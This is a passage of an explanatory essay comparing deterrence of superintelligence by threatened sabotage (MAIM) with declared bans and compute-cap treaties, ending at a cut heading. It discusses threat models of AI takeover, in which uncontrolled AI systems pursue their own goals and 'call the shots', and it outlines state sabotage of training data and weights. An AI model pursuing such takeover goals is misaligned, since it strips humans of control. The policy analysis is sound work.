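# Banning Superintelligence by International Agreement, Compared with Deterring It by Threat

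## What it would mean for states to hold back from superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming and military planning. Nobody has built it, but several large companies say they intend to. There is now a literature on how governments might stop one another from building it first, or stop everyone from building it before anyone knows how to control it. States could threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to build it, or they could openly agree to ban it and verify compliance. The question is which of these they could carry out.

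Definitions of superintelligence differ by only a word or two, but those differences matter when someone has to apply them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which sets out the sabotage approach, defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves out "nearly". A system that was far better than every scientist and general but very bad at teaching small children would therefore meet only the first definition. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from late 2025, describes the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans", which is a higher bar than outperforming a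 typical person. None of these definitions comes with a test that an inspector could run on a model, so the more detailed proposals regulate something easier to measure.

### How near it is

AI models already do part of the research that goes into their successors. The best public evidence on how much this speeds up the research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with about 80 percent of the speed-up tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the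 benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the full automation of AI research now looks much nearer, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after that. Interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. These are judgements, and Cotra and Davidson both rely on one report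 about one company. Still, even if the shortest forecast is wrong, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may come too late.

### Why a state might fear success, a rival's or its own

A state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals. In their examples, AI might make the oceans "transparent", so that no missile submarine could hide, or locate every mobile nuclear launcher on land. Either would weaken a rival's ability to strike back after an attack, which nuclear deterrence depends on. States have considered drastic action against a lesser threat. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.

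A state also has reason to fear its own project, which might produce a system that its makers cannot control. In Toronto lectures in November 2026, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said that in an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Hendrycks and colleagues see much of the danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs carries out AI research autonomously and each generation designs the next. They think that running such a process at full speed with present safeguards would likely lead to a loss of control. They also compare the risks officials might tolerate in a race with the standard the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test. Compton would accept about a three-in-a-million chance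 that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, while officials afraid of falling behind a rival might accept a double-digit percentage risk.

Fear of a rival gives a government as much reason to race to superintelligence as to stop the rival. Only the fear of losing control of the technology gives it reason to stop its own project regardless of what others do. A government that fears its rival but trusts its own engineers to keep control will hold back only in exchange for something, such as the rival's restraint or safety from the rival's sabotage.

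Forbearance is a state's choice not to pursue superintelligence when it could try. Most states hardly face this choice because they lack the means to try, which are mostly chips.

### Training compute and the chips behind it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The similar term FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that a rule can set its limit in either unit.

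The total for a training run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

Computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which at best performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) in a number format common in training. If it achieves 40 percent of this in practice, a thousand H100s would perform about 10²⁴ operations in a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same rate, a hundred thousand H100s would need about five months to perform that many. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

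One H100 chip is only three to ten times as powerful as the hardware in most consumer PCs, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, so leading developers stand out by how many chips they can run together. Analysts measure chip stocks in H100-equivalents, each equal in performance to one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then OpenAI's hardware drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

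Very few firms can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the finest circuits, and three firms make the special memory. The United States has far better access to these products than China. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

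This is why so many proposals focus on hardware. Someone can email a new algorithm across a border, but a hundred thousand chips need a building, a cooling system and a power supply. Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, though, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as only an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Experts disagree about whether to count just the main training run or also the refinement that follows it. A bigger problem is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a result that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²², so an unchanged ceiling would allow far more capable models than its drafters intended.

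### Unspoken restraint and written agreement

Two bakeries face each other across a street, and both stay shut on Sundays. The owners have never discussed it, but each knows that if one opened, the other would follow within a week, and both would lose their day off for little extra business. This is tacit restraint, in which both sides hold back because of expectations and signals, without an agreed text. It took no effort to set up. But if one owner sees the ovens lit across the road on a Sunday, it could be for a wedding order or the start of Sunday trading, and the two have no rule to settle the matter. If they had signed a page that banned Sunday sales, made an exception for weddings and let each look at the other's till, they would have an explicit agreement, but they would have had to negotiate it first.

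States watching one another's data centres could easily struggle to tell what the centres are being used for. From outside, a building used to run a popular chatbot may look much like one used to train a dangerous successor.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. It works by shaping a rival's expectations and doesn't need the rival's consent, so the threat can be left unstated, although a government may also announce it. In arms control, the parties consent to limits on what they will build, hold or do, and usually to some verification, meaning how each checks that the others comply.

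Arms control treaties and deterrence have often gone together. By the early 1970s American and Soviet leaders had concluded that missile defences could weaken deterrence, since a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they agreed to limit such defences, leaving both countries open to attack so that deterrence would keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues use the treaty as a precedent. They argue that threats of sabotage can steady the AI race "without lengthy treaty negotiations", yet they also favour formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres.

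### The four proposals

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to gain AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert tampering or cyberattack if possible and by physical attack on its data centres if not.

A declared prohibition is a public law or treaty that forbids anyone to build superintelligence, permanently or until stated conditions are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support for it.

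A compute-cap treaty legally limits training compute, or the amount of hardware anyone may hold outside supervision. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility.

The fourth proposal would give one international body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a highly secure institution whose member states would forbid such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

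These proposals overlap more than their labels suggest. To protect their institution's monopoly, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest capping everyone else's training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling that Scher and colleagues later chose. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban. MIRI explains that under Article XII of the treaty, states could also carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods had failed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, and imagine the standoff ending in a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence.

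The research organisation RAND has proposed that the United States keep its options open, pursuing both geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the investments RAND recommends include technology to verify possible agreements.

The proposals differ in why a state would hold back. Under MAIM, it does so because it expects to be attacked if it proceeds, and any written understandings serve to keep that threat credible and contained. The other three proposals rely on states accepting a rule, with force available against a state that breaks the rule or never signed.

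### What "achievable" means

A proposal is achievable, whether or not it is wise, if states would accept it, could detect violations and enforce it, and could do all of this in time. Scher and colleagues similarly require a halt to AI development to be verifiable, binding worldwide, and ready by the time governments want it.

Acceptance depends mainly on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, while Hausenloy and colleagues do not address political feasibility in their paper. Threats of sabotage require no agreement, but they do require both sides to accept being vulnerable,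 and each could instead try to hide or harden its data centres.

A state that relies on threats needs to detect superintelligence projects as much as one that relies on a treaty. It cannot sabotage a project it has not found, and it may start a needless conflict if it mistakes an ordinary commercial data centre for a bid for dominance. Enforcing a treaty requires penalties that would hurt even a powerful violator, while a state that carries out a threat must be able to disable a project its rival values highly and be willing to risk retaliation.

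States would have to put the arrangement in place before anyone builds superintelligence, and then detect each breach early enough for a response to make a difference. A state might attempt a breakout, which means racing to build superintelligence in secret or after leaving the agreement. The faster AI research moves, the less warning other states get.

Proposals can also do well on one test at the expense of another. A limit of 16 chips leaves little room for cheating, but it puts a well-funded university laboratory's computing cluster close to the threshold for international supervision. A limit of 100,000 chips would be far easier for governments to sign, but a government could stay within it and still repeat the Grok 4 training run in about five months.

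## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction and partly advice. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that any government close to superintelligence will find its rivals trying to wreck the project, whether or not anyone has recommended this. Their advice is about how to stop such attacks from turning into a war. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis accepts much of the prediction, agreeing that states won't do nothing, but he thinks the threat of sabotage would make a poor deterrent.

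### Why a rival would act

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government will try to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it finishes if it fears that the rival will use the system to dominate it or will lose control of the system. The rival's good intentions would do little to prevent this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

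A private company's project could cause the same alarm as a government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

Researchers disagree about how likely a government is to attack, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates. Some of the doubt is about whether officials will take superintelligence seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives about 70 percent odds that China will come to expect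 an American superintelligence to disempower it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spy agencies don't need much convincing, because their job is to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low. That is a good answer for espionage and hacking, but a missile strike would require convincing a head of government too.

Researchers also disagree about whether either country could get far enough ahead to frighten the other. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AIs took over AI research completely could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Despite their doubts, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to prevent this, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis,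 especially if it could see that its rival's AIs were already improving themselves rapidly.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". The options form an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage. An insider or a hacker tampers with the training data or with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs often go wrong without any help, so the developer may never realise that someone interfered.
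3. Overt cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attack on the data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Abecassis separates these using a standard distinction from deterrence theory. Sabotaging the project is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Threatening a rival's ports or power grid is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by making the rival worse off even if the act succeeds. Most steps on the ladder are denial, which strategists often consider less likely to escalate than punishment.

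Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default situation because the means of attack already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja write that leading developers need data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, that security at most of the companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all this soon would fall behind competitors who spent the same money and time on research. On this view, a government planning to rush to superintelligence should already expect interference, even without an agreement.

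AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, but deterrence also requires leaders to believe that a bid for superintelligence would provoke an attack. Abecassis asks why, if the logic is so strong, nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls on chips. Successful covert sabotage would be hard to see. But Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project on advanced AI, finds little sign that the American or Chinese government is thinking about deterrence in this way. American officials assume that they lead and can stay ahead, and by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. MAIM is therefore better understood as a forecast of what these governments will do once they become frightened.

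### Making the standoff safer

If the standoff is left unmanaged, frightened governments might attack too early, hit the wrong building or mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several ways to maintain the standoff.

Proponents of deterrence want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that each knows what the other might do and how seriously to take it. If Chinese hackers shut down the cooling at an American data centre, Washington should recognise a warning about that project rather than fear an attack on its missile command. Proponents also want governments to develop better cyber weapons against AI projects, so that nobody has to use missiles. And they want governments to stop chip smuggling, because the chips could reach extremists who care little about the consequences and are hard to deter.

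Proponents of this approach say data centres should be built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. The superpowers put missile silos far from large cities during the Cold War for the same reason. Proponents also say governments should leave data centres exposed to attack, because hardening them would look like preparing to seek dominance.

The most ambitious measure is transparency. A state that can inspect its rival's data centres is less likely to bomb one that only runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might carry out some of the inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complied, so that human inspectors would not learn commercial or military secrets. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to allow inspections.

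Abecassis finds this circular. A state that threatens to attack when a rival crosses a red line has to be able to see the crossing. If it needs inspections to see it, it can't use that threat to obtain them. He thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unconnected with AI. States would have reason to resist that as blackmail, and he knows of no precedent for it. Espionage perhaps weakens his objection, since it could reveal enough to justify a demand for a closer look. But the strength of that demand would depend on the quality of the espionage, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

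Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification, so they do not present it as a substitute for agreements. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". In their view, wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations, and states won't hurry to build such a system without pressure, which the threat of sabotage provides.

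This narrows the disagreement with supporters of a treaty, but it also weakens one argument for MAIM, that it needs no negotiation. Two governments that have discussed the escalation ladder, forgone fortifications and let inspectors in have negotiated a good deal of arms control. They could skip those steps and avoid negotiating, but MAIM would then be more dangerous.

### What a threat can do without

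Even so, the minimal version has advantages over a treaty as a place to start. The United States and China can each prepare to disrupt the other's data centres, using agencies that already do this kind of work. Neither needs the other's permission or a conference of a hundred smaller states. They can also threaten countries that would refuse to join a treaty. If both sides believe the threats, both slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count this in favour of deterrence. In a race, each country tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work, but under mutual deterrence it also has to hold back its own.

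Threats also don't require the two sides to agree on a definition of superintelligence. A government making a threat only has to know what would alarm it, and may prefer not to be exact. Hendrycks and Khoja point to American generals who have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test it. They add that the law also relies on inexact terms, since courts regularly apply words like "reasonable".

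Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack when a rival reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be too vague to be credible, because people mean such different things by the term. They would instead draw the red line at the start of an "intelligence recursion", when AI research becomes fully autonomous. Abecassis objects that this line is blurred and comes late. Models that get better at ordinary programming also get better at AI research, and the help they give researchers grows gradually, so a developer could approach full automation in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. METR gave a wide range of estimates for the speed-up at Anthropic even after weeks of inside access, which shows how hard it would be to judge when the line had been crossed. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and then decide whether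 to attack.

The two sides also disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would reach a decisive advantage before rivals could identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest this would take months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. They add that with inspections in place, states could set earlier red lines with a wider margin.

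A third attraction of threats is that they seem to need no trust. Hendrycks and Khoja say flatly that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest criticise them for overlooking the possibility that a country could earn some trust, by making promises it would be penalised for breaking or by limiting what it can do. But much of their own analysis shows how difficult this is. A country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with overwhelming power, and penalties that look large now might look trivial then. Its leaders may change or change their minds. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which China would be unsure whether an American superintelligence could dominate it, whether the United States would get one, and whether Washington would want to use it that way. Partial reassurance might then be enough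 to prevent an attack.

Threats also need trust, though of a different kind. A government will stop its project under threat only if it expects stopping to make it safer. If it thinks the sabotage will continue anyway, or that the rival will carry on with its own project in secret, it gains little by stopping. Covert sabotage makes this trust harder to establish. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the fear of sabotage deters regardless. They may be right about the fear, but a developer whose training run has failed for unknown reasons can't tell whether the rival has stopped interfering, and the rival has no easy way to prove that it has.

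A threat requires no signed agreement, but a lasting arrangement between two countries that threaten each other still depends on what each believes about the other's restraint. Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM depends on China preferring the risk of war to American domination, and on the United States preferring to back down rather than fight. If Washington expected Beijing to back down first, both could press on.

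### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a play on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Neither side could win by striking first, so neither had much reason to. The ability to retaliate after an attack is called a secure second strike. Submarines provided much of it because an attacker could not be sure of finding them all.

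The best-known criticism of the comparison came from RAND in the same month as the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that MAIM would make both sides nervous instead of cautious. Waiting did not make a government less safe under MAD as long as nobody launched an attack, but a government that waits under MAIM may miss its last chance to stop its rival, and it will have trouble knowing when that chance is about to pass. They predict intense mutual suspicion and, possibly, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In 2026, Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because it would make striking first the policy when peace had rested on neither side being able to do so successfully.

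Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it matters. They say the parallel with MAD was a teaching device and the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. MAIM doesn't need a secure second strike because it works by preemption, whereas MAD works by retaliation after an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also think critics hold MAIM to a standard that MAD never met, since nuclear deterrence survived even though its theoretical assumptions were strained. Their aim is also more modest, because MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify, while MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades.

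This reply answers some objections, including the complaint that a victim might not know whom to retaliate against, but it also weakens one argument for MAIM. The original paper introduced MAIM as "a deterrence regime resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction", and much of the idea's appeal is that MAD seems to have worked. If MAIM works by a different mechanism, the long nuclear peace is not much evidence for it. The Iranian comparison is closer, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

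Rehman and colleagues also call MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance has already made the coercive move. They concede that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as officials understand what it could do. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which they say would have sounded absurd in 1930.

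Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that the dangers RAND describes come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could push governments into early attacks even if no one had drawn up an escalation ladder. Whether this is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would bring power. Mazarr expects it to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing before many discoveries become useful. If so, attack may never look like the only option, and threatening it would create an avoidable danger. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, governments will face the danger with or without MAIM and can only choose whether to manage it.

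METR's findings at Anthropic, which came after Mazarr wrote, make a rapid acceleration of AI research more plausible than it looked at the start of 2026. But they don't show how quickly better models would lead to better submarines or missile defences, which is the step his argument depends on most.

### Alternatives and revisions since 2025

Mazarr proposes an arrangement he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. This reverses MAIM's advice on fortification, since Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr wants them to be able to survive an attack, because survivable arsenals made nuclear deterrence stable.

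Another RAND essay, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is explicitly not meant to restrict the pace of progress towards advanced AI. Mueller, like Mazarr, co-wrote the 2025 commentary.

These plans might well make war less likely than MAIM would, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. That is a serious gap for a government that fears losing control of its own system. If both countries' data centres are safe from attack, each can proceed as fast as its engineers allow. The restraint that Patell and Guest discuss leaves the same gap, because a country that makes a promise about how it will use powerful AI may still go on to build it.

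Writers who want to keep the threat of sabotage but also hold back superintelligence have tended to move towards explicit rules. Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, where monitoring is more practical. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a "Multi-Sovereign MAIM", which would build the threat of sabotage into an international organisation that controls computing resources. Changes like these would make sabotage a way of enforcing limits on hardware, and MAIM would then differ from a compute-cap treaty only in whether the limits are written down.

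### Forbearance or delay

Sabotage deters a state from building superintelligence only if the prospect of being sabotaged makes trying seem pointless or not worth the losses. A state that is repairing its data centres has not decided to stop, though its project may look abandoned for a while.

Rehman and colleagues doubt that it would, for a simple reason. A government that gives in to the threat loses its project, and a government that ignores the threat and suffers the attack also loses its project. If those are the two outcomes, it may as well try. Suppose a project costs $200 billion and a government values success at $10 trillion. Even if sabotage stopped nine such projects in ten, the government would expect to come out $800 billion ahead by trying:

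0.1 × $10 trillion − $200 billion = $800 billion

Sabotage would have to work more than 98 percent of the time before trying to build superintelligence became a losing bet. The figures are invented, but they show that the more valuable superintelligence seems, the more reliable sabotage has to be. Adding a threat of punishment lowers the success rate needed. If the attacker also did $2 trillion of damage elsewhere each time it stopped the project, a 90 percent success rate would be more than enough to deter the attempt. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would drift from denial towards punishment, with a much greater danger of war.

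Governments don't always calculate like this. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might give up a project that would probably fail, even if success would be extremely valuable. Fear of losing control would also make success less valuable to them. But he notes that leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may accept risks they would normally refuse.

Abecassis is sceptical that sabotage would be reliable. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips may be spread across many sites and owners, and operators can switch them off when an attack begins. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China regularly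 sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He acknowledges that a few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they fit the rest of his case.

The growth of the industry makes damage easier to absorb. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's stock of computing power grew more than sixteenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Losing half its chips would set a company growing at that pace back about six months, and losing 11 percent would set it back about one month. An attack on the supply of new chips would have a longer effect, because the company could no longer replace what it had lost.

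Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. A rival determined to build it regardless would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. If the threats focused on the most dangerous methods, above all the intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a slower and safer route. And if it refused inspections, fortified its data centres and carried on after repeated warnings, everyone would know what it intended. They doubt that a government expecting all this would go ahead.

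How long the delay could last depends on how long AI projects remain easy to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider deterrence promising, worry that better monitoring will make covert sabotage harder. They say that if AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, governments could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Developers have reasons unrelated to MAIM to improve their security, such as keeping criminals from stealing their models, so the milder options could disappear without any government deciding to defy its rivals.

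## The case for a declared prohibition

A government that relies on deterrence can keep its red lines vague or secret. Campaigners for a prohibition want a clear, public limit that binds their own governments and companies as well as foreign ones.

The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control.

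The political range of the signatories is more surprising than the presence of Prince Harry, whom Bloomberg put first in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They include both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also names Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, both signed. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, when there were a little over 50,000 of them. The Future of Life Institute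 gave the total as 134,015 on its website in 2026. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, and neither page explains the difference.

The signatories do not all want the same thing. Bengio talks about what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he presumably thinks someone might build it one day. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as a request for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

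The statement is short enough for all its signatories to agree on, but it leaves out most of what a legislator would need. It does not say who would judge whether scientists agree, or whether there would be a consensus if 80 percent of AI researchers thought a design was safe and 20 percent thought it would kill everyone. Public buy-in could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in all of them. The statement also does not say who would enforce the prohibition. Even the campaign's definition of superintelligence varies. Hardin's announcement describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's site says "essentially all". An AI that beat everyone at chemistry, law and programming but wrote poor novels might meet only the first definition.

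### What a public line could do

According to its site, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. An engineer who privately thinks a project is reckless may keep quiet because colleagues seem happy with it. Once hundreds of respected people have publicly said the same thing, the engineer risks less by speaking up, and a company finds it harder to present superintelligence as a normal business goal. Public opposition could therefore stigmatise the work before any law exists.

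There is a little evidence that a prohibition can win support from people inside the companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of leading developers endorsed an American bill to ban superintelligence, which their industry is trying to build. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, did so by name. A handful of employees cannot stop a company, however.

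A prohibition also applies directly to companies. Deterrence by sabotage is aimed at governments, and a private developer might learn what is forbidden only after its project has been sabotaged. Under a criminal law, the company's directors would know in advance. The law would also let a government stop a dangerous project on its own territory that foreign saboteurs may be unwilling or unable to attack. This power matters most to a government that fears losing control of the technology.

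Citizens can also help bring about a prohibition by asking a legislator to support a bill and checking how he or she votes. They can't easily campaign for covert sabotage or find out whether it happened. Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, expects it to force the government to take the threat seriously.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026, makes the campaigners' case for extending the prohibition worldwide. Andrea Miotti co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a single international developer and now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. He argues that superintelligence would be an agent pursuing its own objectives rather than a weapon its owner could aim, and that nobody knows how to control something so much more capable than people. A country that built it would therefore endanger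 itself, so no country has an interest in anyone building it, "including itself". Governments that accepted this would ban superintelligence at home, check on one another, and respond to an outsider's attempt to build it with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti wants them to start soon, because within a few years better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence so much that monitoring becomes impossible.

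If Miotti is right that superintelligence cannot be controlled, no state can gain by building it first, and states that accept a ban give up only something that would harm them. But a government that trusts its own engineers to control superintelligence will think it is giving up something valuable, and will want its rivals to give something up in return. So the argument for a prohibition is most persuasive to people who already believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable, which is one reason campaigners work so hard to convince politicians of this.

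Miotti also points out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. This is weaker support for a prohibition than it looks, because nine countries have nuclear weapons today and have only refrained from using them. A state can store a warhead for decades without using it, but by Miotti's own account it could not safely keep a superintelligence in the same way.

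Other campaigners would go beyond sanctions. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an article on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts limited military action against a country that refuses to comply, even at the risk of war. It says governments should make this clear beforehand so that nobody miscalculates. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction give similar advice about their escalation ladder. But obeying a rule that a rival has also promised to follow is easier for leaders to defend at home than conceding to that rival's threat. The first article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets such a rule, barring member states from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards it.

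### Two attempts at a law

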